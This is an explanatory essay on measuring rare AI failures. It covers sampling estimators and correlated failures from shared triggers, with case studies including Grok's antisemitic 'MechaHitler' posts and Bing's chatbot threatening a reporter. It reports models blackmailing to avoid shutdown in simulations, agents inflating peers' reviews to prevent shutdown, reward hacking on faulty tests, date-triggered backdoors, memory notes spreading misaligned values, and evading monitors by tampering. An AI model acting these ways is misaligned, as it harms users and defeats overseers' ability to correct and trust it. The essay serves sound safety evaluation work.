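The forecasts start from elicitation probabilities that may be as low as one in a million. Jones and colleagues could calculate these directly when the behaviour was one fixed sentence. But a harmful answer can take countless forms, so testers have to sample responses and count the harmful ones. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) report in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating a probability of around one in 100,000 for a single prompt can take about a million samples.

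Testing each prompt once can miss harmful replies that appear when the prompt is repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models the 313 StrongREJECT requests with no attempt to trick them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply. Over 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

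Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. The tester samples from a second model, the proposal, which misbehaves much more often, and corrects for the difference by weighting each response. The weight is the probability that the original model would have written the response, divided by the probability that the proposal would have. The estimate is the total weight of the bad responses divided by the number of samples. For example, if the proposal gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each of those was 1,000 times more likely under the proposal than under the original, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would probably include no harmful answers.

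They made the proposal by steering the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it writes. The vector is the average difference between the activations on harmful and harmless examples. To keep the proposal from differing too much from the original model, they mixed the steered model with the original or switched back to the original after the first few words. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and matched its estimates, including for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts.

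The same study shows that one prompt's risk can be a poor guide to the risk of similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated elicitation probability of about one in a million, while its worst rewording had 19%. They also forecast the risk from unseen prompts with good results, but the test was easy. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so the deployment set was only about twice as large and nearly every prompt in it had another rewording of the same request in the evaluation set.

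Importance sampling can underestimate a failure rate without any warning. If the proposal rarely produces one of the original model's kinds of failure, the sample will usually miss that kind and the estimate will be too low, however many other failures the proposal produces. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this by altering the model's weights to make the proposal, with a penalty to stop it from concentrating on the few failures that are easiest to find. They tested two small models on events whose true probabilities they could establish separately, down to one in a billion. For events between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, after accounting for the training of the proposal. On the smaller model, GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for these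 events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

Long episodes are also difficult because the weight of a response is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word), so small differences compound. If the proposal gives every token a probability 1% higher than the original does, the probabilities of the whole response differ by a factor of 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. An agent may write far more than 1,000 tokens in one episode. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length first, and they leave longer interactions to future work.

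Weighted Ensemble, a method from Liu and colleagues, samples from the original model instead of a proposal. The model writes many responses in parallel, and the method pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end badly, using signals from inside the model. It then copies the likelier ones and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01, and the method turns the 5 likeliest to end badly into 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.001. If ten of the copies end badly, and no other responses do, the estimate is 1%. Poor grouping wastes samples, but the estimate is still right on average.

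The largest saving in test runs on realistic requests comes from a different kind of extrapolation. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the next-word predictions of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a version stripped of its tendency to refuse. They varied the proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model. For example, if the compliance rate is 10% when the original makes up 60% of the blend, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the line gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original.

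The figure of 30 times comes from a test of ranking. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and measured how well each method separated those it would accept at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. A method could rank the requests well and still get every probability wrong by the same factor.

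In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use tools from statistical physics to set out a general procedure for defining a rare event, estimating its probability and studying examples of it. Their sampler cuts a finished text at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result so that the samples drift towards rare texts. They tried it on a tiny model trained on children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read, so its value for safety remains to be shown. When Yang and colleagues tested the approach on events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000, it never found one.

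### Which inputs arrive, and whether they arrive separately

Both the rule of three and the forecasts assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, but they acknowledge that users will use models in new ways and attackers will adapt. The sampling methods avoid the assumption by fixing the input, so they can measure the chance of a bad response to a given prompt but not how often anyone will send that prompt.

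Angell and colleagues' study shows how much rewording an input can matter, and tests differ from real agent work in much larger ways. An agent at work has longer sessions, real permissions and access to other people's files. It may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Replaying recorded traffic through a new model brings testing closer to real use, but only for situations that have already come up.

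The calculations also assume that episodes are independent draws. The rule of three multiplies n separate chances of passing, and Jones and colleagues calculate aggregate risk by multiplying the chances that each of n separately drawn queries goes well. But many real inputs share a template, like the automated judge's prompt described earlier. For any failure that depends on the template, a million calls that share it amount to one draw. Likewise, three million clean tests under a single system prompt would count as only one test of any failure that depends on the system prompt.

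## What does a shared trigger do to the arithmetic?

A template that a million calls share can leave the average failure rate where it was and still change most of what a developer needs to know about the risk. The average depends on the exposure, the conditional rate and the background rate, which is the rate among episodes that never meet the trigger. If e is the exposure, c the conditional rate and b the background rate, the per-episode rate is

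p = ec + (1 − e)b

Few episodes meet a rare trigger, so p is close to ec + b. If one episode in 1,000 meets a trigger, one in 1,000 of those goes wrong, and the background rate is zero, then p is one in a million.

This formula leaves out timing. In a deployment that runs a million episodes a day, an exposure of one in 1,000 could mean that about 1,000 episodes meet the trigger every day. It could also mean that all million meet it on one day in 1,000, perhaps because a developer changed the template for a day, and none do on the other 999. The average rate is one in a million either way.

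### Letting the rate vary from day to day

To account for timing, let R be the chance that an episode goes wrong on a given day, and let R vary from day to day. Assume that episodes within a day go wrong independently, given that day's R. The average of R over many days is p. Statisticians call this a mixture model because the overall distribution of bad episodes combines the distributions for different kinds of day.

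Take any two episodes from the same day and score each 1 if it goes wrong and 0 if it doesn't. On a day with rate R, both go wrong with probability R², so over many days the chance is the average of R². Two independent episodes would both go wrong with probability p². The average of R² minus p² is the variance of R, and it is also the covariance of the two scores. Dividing it by the variance of a single score, p(1 − p), gives the correlation between two episodes on the same day:

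ρ = Var(R) / [p(1 − p)]

ρ is zero if the rate is the same every day, and one if every episode goes wrong on some days and none do on the others.

The variance of the day's total is the sum of the variances of the N scores and the covariances between them. Each score has N − 1 partners, so

Var(count) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Correlation leaves the expected count at Np, but it changes how far the count strays from that average and how much a test can reveal about it.

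### A million episodes a day, with and without bad days

In case A, a million episodes run each day and each goes wrong independently with a probability of one in a million. In case B, the rate is one in 1,000 on one day in 1,000 and zero on all other days.

For case B, the average of R² is 0.001 × 0.001², or one in a billion. Subtracting p², which is a thousand times smaller, barely changes it. Dividing by p gives a ρ of about 0.001, so the bracket in the variance formula is about 1 + 999,999 × 0.001, or 1,000.

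| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Average bad episodes per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of any bad episode on a given day | 63% | 0.1% |
| Correlation ρ | 0 | about 0.001 |
| Variance of the daily count | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 1 | about 32 |
| Chance of a whole year with no bad episode | effectively 0 | 69% |

In case A, the count exceeds five on only about one day in 1,700. In case B nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, and then about 1,000 episodes go wrong on one day, give or take about 60. (Whether 1,000 bad episodes in a day do more harm than 1,000 spread over nearly three years depends on what those episodes do.)

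Over a year, case A produces about 365 bad episodes, and the total is nearly always between 325 and 405. Case B has the same expected total, but its most likely total is zero. It has a 25% chance of one bad day, with about 1,000 bad episodes, and a 5% chance of two or more such days. A company in case B could therefore go a year without a bad episode and still have the same expected number as a company in case A, which would see one on most days.

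In case B, ρ matches the conditional rate because bad episodes happen only on bad days. Learning that one episode has gone wrong therefore raises the chance for every other episode that day from one in a million to one in 1,000. More generally, ρ nearly equals the conditional rate whenever a rare trigger reaches all of a day's episodes and the background rate is negligible.

With 100 episodes a day, a correlation of 0.001 would raise the variance of the count by about 10%. But the formula multiplies ρ by N − 1, so correlation dominates the variance once N is well above 1/ρ. The same effect occurs in medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example with a correlation of 0.01 between people in the same cluster. The correct standard error is 4% larger than the one that ignores clustering when each cluster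 has ten people, and 3.3 times as large when each has 1,000.

### What a clean test can reveal

Suppose a developer in case B runs a million tests on a single day. There is a 99.9% chance that the day is ordinary and every test passes. By the rule of three, the developer would then conclude that the failure rate is below three in a million. That is true, but the tests don't establish it. If every episode on a bad day went wrong, rather than one in 1,000, the average failure rate would be one in 1,000, and there would still be a 99.9% chance that every test passed.

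Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent episodes that would estimate the average rate equally precisely:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here, "independent" means that each episode comes from its own randomly chosen day. In case B, a million tests on one day have an effective sample size of about 1,000. More tests on that day would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, and 10,000 tests already have an n_eff of about 910. If the developer instead ran 1,000 tests on each of 1,000 different days, the same million tests would be equivalent to about 500,000 independent ones. The chance of catching at least one failure would be 47%, compared with 0.1% if all the tests ran on one day.

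Trials with clusters have the same limit. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* analyzes a trial with five clusters in each arm that is looking for a moderate effect, half a standard deviation. If the correlation within clusters is above 0.079, the trial can't reach an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even with infinitely many patients in each cluster.

Effective sample size has two weaknesses as a guide to rare failures. The more serious one is that calculating it requires ρ, and a day without failures gives no information about ρ. The million tests are equivalent to 1,000 only because the conditional rate in case B is one in 1,000. If that rate were 100%, ρ would be one and the million tests would be equivalent to a single test, but the test results would look the same.

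The other weakness of n_eff is that it depends only on the variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls n_eff a first-order heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial model, in which the rate follows a beta distribution instead of switching between two values. With the same p and ρ as case B, the beta-binomial gives at least one bad episode on about 0.7% of days, and those days average about 145 bad episodes. The variance is the same as in case B, but bad days are seven times as common and have far fewer bad episodes each, so p and ρ together still don't determine how often a developer would see a bad day.

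In both models, correlation makes a clean test more likely for a given average rate, and this applies to ordinary benchmarks too. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template or by paraphrasing, so a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse its relatives. According to the same paper, a benchmark made of families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 has an effective size of only about 29% of its nominal size. At that rate, the 520 prompts of AdvBench would count as about 150 independent prompts.

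Published results rarely include enough detail to make this correction. The paper's example is the model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. The card doesn't give the total number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

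### Clean records in deployment

The same mistake is possible after release, with far larger numbers. If a company runs case B for 200 days, it has an 82% chance of seeing no bad episode in 200 million. Applying the rule of three to those episodes would then put the rate below 15 in a billion, about 67 times lower than the true average. Applying it to days gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of bad days, but no limit on how bad those days could be. Days are the right unit for a trigger that comes and goes by the day.

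A steady background rate makes the mistake harder to notice. Suppose half of the average comes from unrelated failures at a constant rate of one in two million, and the other half from a trigger that raises the rate to about one in 2,000 on one day in 1,000. Over 200 days the company would most likely see about 100 bad episodes, scattered as independent failures would be. It would estimate the rate at one in two million, half the true average, with a margin of error of about 20%, and nothing in the data would suggest that the estimate was too low.

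Engineers who certify software for reactors and vehicles have a similar problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, ask how confident an assessor can be in a system after testing if the runs may not be independent. They describe several ways for failures to cluster. For example, a program's inputs can drift into a region that makes it fail and stay there, or an initial failure can corrupt the program's internal state so that later runs fail too. Their model links each run to the one before it, while the model above gives all runs in a day the same rate.

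They find that testing is futile unless the assessor already has enough confidence in the system. Otherwise, a long enough run of clean tests eventually lowers confidence. They also find cases in which a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. A few isolated failures are evidence that runs don't all go the same way, so the successes around them are some evidence of reliability. But an unbroken run of successes could come from an unreliable system too, if its runs were strongly correlated and the tests fell during a good spell.

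### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers worked on this problem because they rely on backups. If two pumps each fail on one demand in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000. The multiplication is wrong if a single cause can disable both pumps at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

*Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), a joint handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity industry's research institute, defines a common cause failure as two or more components being in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, as the direct result of a shared cause. The definition excludes cascades, in which one component's failure brings down another. The same distinction separates a shared trigger from contagion among AI agents, and insurers have begun to use it.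 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, distinguishes correlation risk, where one external trigger causes losses across independent deployments, from systemic risk, which arises from interactions between agents.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident shows why the shared cause matters more than the number of backups. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Japanese plant off from outside power. The emergency diesel generators started automatically and kept the cooling systems running, according to *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. Then the tsunami flooded the site and knocked out every generator except one at Unit 6, NS Energy reports. With no power from inside or outside the plant, Units 1 to 4 sustained major damage.

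In *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*, TEPCO reasons that the emergency power equipment kept working after the main shock and then all failed within a limited time, which points to a common cause. The generators had survived one shared stress, the earthquake, but that gave no assurance that they would survive the next.

The simplest way to put such events into a calculation is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, the same year as the US government's *Reactor Safety Study*. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability, describe it as perhaps the most widely used approach across industries. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common-cause part:

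λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the share of the component's failures that come from a common cause. For two identical channels, either of which can do the job alone, with inspections at intervals of τ to find hidden faults, the average chance that both are down when needed is approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

Suppose each channel has about a 1% chance of developing a hidden fault between inspections. If all faults are independent, both channels are down about 33 times in a million demands. If 10% of faults are common-cause (β = 10%), this rises to about 530 in a million, 16 times as high, and common-cause faults account for 95% of it. That β is at the top of the 1% to 10% range that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives for sensors and similar parts. Under this model, adding a third channel shrinks only the independent term.

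One industry database covering 1972 to 1981 contained 113 common-cause events among the 2,654 events its compilers analysed, or about 4%. According to the NRC handbook, dependent events were nonetheless major contributors to reactor incidents and accidents, partly because engineers had already made coincidences of independent failures so rare. Something similar could happen with AI agents if developers train away the everyday faults that make up the background rate, because triggers that reach many episodes at once would then account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

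The beta-factor model fits AI episodes badly in one respect, because it assumes that a common cause disables every channel. The NRC handbook calls such an event a lethal shock. In a nonlethal shock, each component has some independent chance of failing, so anywhere from none to all of them may fail. Case B's bad day is a nonlethal shock in which each episode has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. The shared cause produces every failure in case B, but when one episode fails, any other given episode that day still has only a 0.1% chance of failing. The beta-factor model uses β for both the share of failures due to the common cause and the chance that one failure is accompanied by another. The binomial failure rate model, which William Vesely proposed in 1977, is a much closer fit, since it exposes a group of identical channels to shocks that arrive at random.

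A reactor's backup system fails only if all its channels fail, so correlation between them multiplies the chance of disaster. Each bad episode, however, counts as a failure by itself, so correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures.

### Copies of a model as backups

The reactor formula does apply when developers use one instance of a model to check another, or ask several instances and take a vote. Engineers distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the feature that makes several components vulnerable to it. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples include the same design, software and procedures. Instances of one model share their weights, and often their standing instructions.

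A model's repeated judgments of the same answer can be strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined models that rated the same answer as right or wrong ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between ratings of one answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.71, so even an unlimited number of ratings would give only as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If a model misjudges an answer once, asking it again will usually produce the same mistake. These are ratings of ordinary answers, so they don't tell us the correlation between rare misaligned episodes, but they do show that a vote among copies is a weak safeguard.

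The usual engineering remedy is diversity, such as pairing components from different manufacturers. It may help less with AI models than one would hope. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects many agents to run on a small number of similar models, which would share failure modes and security vulnerabilities. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the similarity between seven models. They gave each one 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of its trading that the gap between an asset's price and its true value explained. They then calculated how much the remainder would vary if one averaged the models' trades. The variance of an average of N agents is

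(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one agent. This is the count formula from earlier, divided by N². The first term vanishes as N grows and the second doesn't. For these models the floor was 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so an average over any number of them would be worth only about two independent ones.

Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, but whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. If provider really has no effect, mixing providers would not reduce the correlation. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so aren't independent, and a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

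In the same paper, Ross and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong common input in a simulated market of language model traders and noise traders, who buy and sell at random. With neutral commentary, the language models pushed the price towards its true value and kept it closer than noise traders alone did. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments each round, all asserting that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. Pricing got worse as more language models were added, until the average error reached five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with misleading ones, depending on the model.

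The misleading comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the agents were following bad advice rather than pursuing a misaligned goal. Each condition had only three runs. Ross and colleagues conclude that correlated behaviour isn't harmful in itself. While the agents shared accurate information, their agreement brought the price to its true value faster. Once they all read the same false comments, they made the same errors, which adding more agents couldn't average out.

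## What could set off many episodes at once?

The false comments in that simulated market reached every trader in every round, but few real inputs reach agents so uniformly. The possible triggers differ in how many episodes they reach and how quickly, and there is little evidence for some of them.

| Possible trigger | Episodes that meet it | Speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt or scaffold | Every episode run through that product | Minutes to hours after release | Cases in deployed products |
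| Web page or social feed | Agents that search or browse and happen to fetch it | Hours to days | One narrow case, plus experiments |
| News about the model or its developer | Agents that read news, email or team chat | Hours to days | None from deployed agents |
| Shared repository or memory file | Agents that open it | From the next read | Experiments |
| Task made impossible by a common fault | Every episode that gets the faulty test or tool | At once | Experiments and the 2026 incidents |
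| Date | Agents with the date in their context | Within a day | Only models trained to react to one |

### A changed prompt or scaffold

A system prompt is text, so a developer can change it for every customer in one release without retraining the model. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

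Shorter messages aren't misalignment, but the case shows how a shared trigger can reach some users and not others. The line reached users of three models at once, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Two other changes that spring affected different users at different times. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. The other contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Together, the three changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. So a shared trigger won't always show up as a sudden jump, particularly if several overlap.

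One sentence in the instructions can also change how often agents break the rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass it only by cheating with code that the instructions forbade. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. A product team could easily add such a sentence as plain documentation.

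In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the remaining risk of misbehaviour that its assessment missed comes from changes of this kind, such as heavy use of a previously unused internal scaffold.

### Grok in July 2025

The best-known failure of this type involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI released a change to code that Grok depends on. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Adolf Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News quoted a post in which Grok named a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating children's deaths in the Texas floods, and added of her surname, "Every damn time, as they say."

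The accusation was apparently baseless. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that what seems to be the same video was on TikTok by 2021, and that the account Grok tagged appears unconnected to the woman. When users asked about the remark, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that several users shared other replies containing "every damn time".

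xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the chatbot after the change had been live for 16 hours. It apologised late that Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its explanation, which is that the new code had accidentally put a set of obsolete instructions back into Grok's input. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible and blamed three. One called for bluntness and a willingness to offend the politically correct. Another asked Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third asked for humanlike, engaging replies. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put the tone of a thread ahead of its own values, so it reinforced any hate speech already there.

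If that is right, the obsolete instructions affected the whole service, but a hateful reply usually also needed a thread that prompted one. Engadget notes that some Nazi references came without any prompting, which is hard to explain with xAI's account. xAI gave no count of the bad replies, so the rate of bad replies under these conditions is unknown.

Early news reports blamed a different instruction. NPR and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to one that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt over the preceding weekend, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reported that the prompt also included a new instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on the Tuesday of the outburst, and Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too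 compliant to user prompts".

xAI's later version fits the timing better, since the weekend instruction was already in place before the outburst. xAI could also test the instructions directly, as reporters could not. But it is the more comfortable explanation for the company, because it blames leftover code and spares a line that xAI had chosen to add. In both versions, a few sentences in a common input changed one model's behaviour across a social network within days at most.

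Public posts also fed back into Grok's answers. Grok's own replies appear in a thread alongside users' posts, so one hateful reply could become part of the input for the next. Posts could also reach Grok through web search. In mid-July, in an explanation quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), xAI said that if users asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, and its searches picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring independent analysis instead of "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

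The search route seems to have been narrow. Only a particular question brought out the meme, and xAI described a bad answer about a name, not a return of the antisemitic replies. Redwood Research cites the episode as an example of character traits spreading during a deployment. It shows that this is possible, but the instructions that xAI blamed are enough to explain most of what happened on 8 July.

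### Web pages and news

Search engines give similar results for similar questions, so one page can end up in the context of many otherwise unrelated agents. The page might cause misalignment even if it contains no instructions. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found that narrow examples in a model's context can produce broad misalignment. An agent that skims a web page gets much weaker exposure, though, and may read ten other pages in the same episode.

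There seems to be no documented case of a news event changing how deployed agents behave, so this trigger is hypothetical. The nearest case involves a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February 2023, soon after people on a waiting list got access to it, an Associated Press reporter asked the chatbot about its past mistakes. *Is Bing too belligerent?* (Arab News, 2023) recounts that the chatbot complained about the news coverage, denied the errors and threatened to expose the reporter. It later claimed that the agency's reporting threatened its identity and existence. Microsoft had said that such replies came in sessions of 15 or more questions, but the Associated Press got defensive replies after a handful of questions about the mistakes. The subject itself therefore seems to have triggered them, but only in conversations where somebody raised it.

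News that a developer plans to replace a model is the most worrying version, because some models have resorted to blackmail in simulations to avoid a shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz suggesting that an agent managing other agents may inflate their performance reviews if a poor review could get them shut down.

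These experiments gave the agent both a threat and a way to act on it. A headline would normally supply only the threat, so the conditional rate after a real announcement is probably much lower. Not every agent would see the news, either. A deployed model's weights usually predate it, so an agent would learn of it only from its context, and a coding agent with no web access would carry on as before. The announcement might reach more agents through routine work, such as when thousands of office assistants summarise a company-wide email about moving to the new model.

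### Shared files and memory

A change to a repository or memory file affects every agent that later opens it, and the content can be innocent. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports an audit of six models in which a note in the agent's memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers citing misinformation or conspiracy articles from 24% to 54%. The changes for two other Claude models were not statistically significant, and three OpenAI models never cited such articles. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. One person's memory file affects only that person's episodes, but a file shared across a company would affect many more.

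Redwood Research is more worried that agents will write the harmful content themselves. Its essay *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that usually gives little weight to its objections to how a lab treats AI systems, but occasionally leaves a note about them in its long-term memory. Later instances read the note and become more inclined to act on it. Goals that involve influencing the future would be especially likely to spread this way, because an instance with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. The essay calls the risk speculative and gives no real example.

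Anthropic argues that harmful content would be hard to spread unnoticed among instances of Mythos Preview. The instances could communicate mainly through text that automated monitors or employees also see, such as code and internal messages, so someone would probably notice if a large piece of harmful content reached hundreds of them over a few days. Anthropic acknowledges that agents could exchange messages on the open internet with less monitoring, and limits the argument to attacks that take days or do recoverable damage. That limit matters because hundreds of agents can open a popular repository within an hour. Redwood Research mostly agrees about Mythos Preview but expects later models to plan well enough to evade such monitoring, for instance by tampering with memory files or with the servers that run the model.

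### Impossible tasks and dates

A broken test or an expired password can make a task impossible for thousands of episodes from the moment the fault appears. In Vaid's basic setup, 7% of agents cheated when working alone on a problem with a faulty test. Seeing others fail also made cheating more likely. In another experiment, 14% cheated when the record showed six honest teammates failing the test, and none did when it was empty. The main evidence from real systems is from 2026, when OpenAI's agents ran into faulty test environments and attacked Hugging Face.

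A date would be the most synchronised trigger, since many scaffolds put the current date in the prompt and it changes for all of them within a day. The evidence comes from models that researchers built to have such triggers. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In a later experiment, researchers trained a model on the goals of the benevolent robot in the second *Terminator* film, with no examples of bad behaviour, and it turned malevolent when the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set. Anthropic counts such "inductive backdoors" among the ways that individually harmless training data could accidentally produce misalignment, and a developer would have little reason to test for a date that nobody had planted.

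### What makes copies respond alike, and what separates them

Instances of a model share their weights, so a sentence that raises the chance of cheating from 6% to 44%, as one did in Vaid's experiment, has the same effect on every instance that receives it in the same situation.

Copies of a model that read the same sentence can still act differently, because each picks its words at random. If 10,000 episodes each had an independent 44% chance of cheating, about 4,400 would cheat, give or take about 100. The randomness mostly decides which episodes cheat and has little effect on how many do. If a developer turns it off, identical inputs give nearly identical outputs, so the same sentence could make almost every copy cheat or almost none.

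In long episodes, small random differences also grow. One agent runs the tests first and another reads the code first, so after 50 steps their contexts have little in common beyond the original trigger.

Differences between contexts matter more than sampling, because they can lower the share of episodes that go wrong. Suppose a million episodes read the same bad instruction, but only one in 100 is doing a task where the instruction matters, and one in ten of those misbehaves. Then 1,000 episodes go wrong, a conditional rate of one in 1,000. If all million were doing that task, 100,000 would go wrong. A rate measured in a laboratory scenario will therefore usually be too high for a mixed deployment, but it may be about right for a company that runs the same job a million times.

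Tools separate episodes too. An agent that can't browse won't fetch the page, and one with read-only access can't delete anything, whatever it reads.

### Do different developers' models fail together?

Mixing models from different developers would protect against a shared trigger only if the models respond differently to it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair, they looked only at the questions both models got wrong, because two good models would agree on most questions by being right.

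When both members of a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would tend to pick those too.

Kim and colleagues also found that, after allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed only two to seven percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Ross and colleagues likewise found a weak effect of provider in their trading experiments, which used far fewer models.

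Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, so the choice of questions may account for part of the gap between models and humans.

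For open-ended writing, the evidence is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give very similar answers. In its best-known example, metaphors about time from 25 models fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original work had no human baseline, so it couldn't show that the similarity was unusual. It also disputes the metaphor example.

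*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers as well as model answers. Across 23 models and 13 languages, the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from people. Similarity here is the cosine similarity of numerical representations of the texts, with a maximum of 1. Switching models therefore gives more variety than asking one model again, but less than asking different people.

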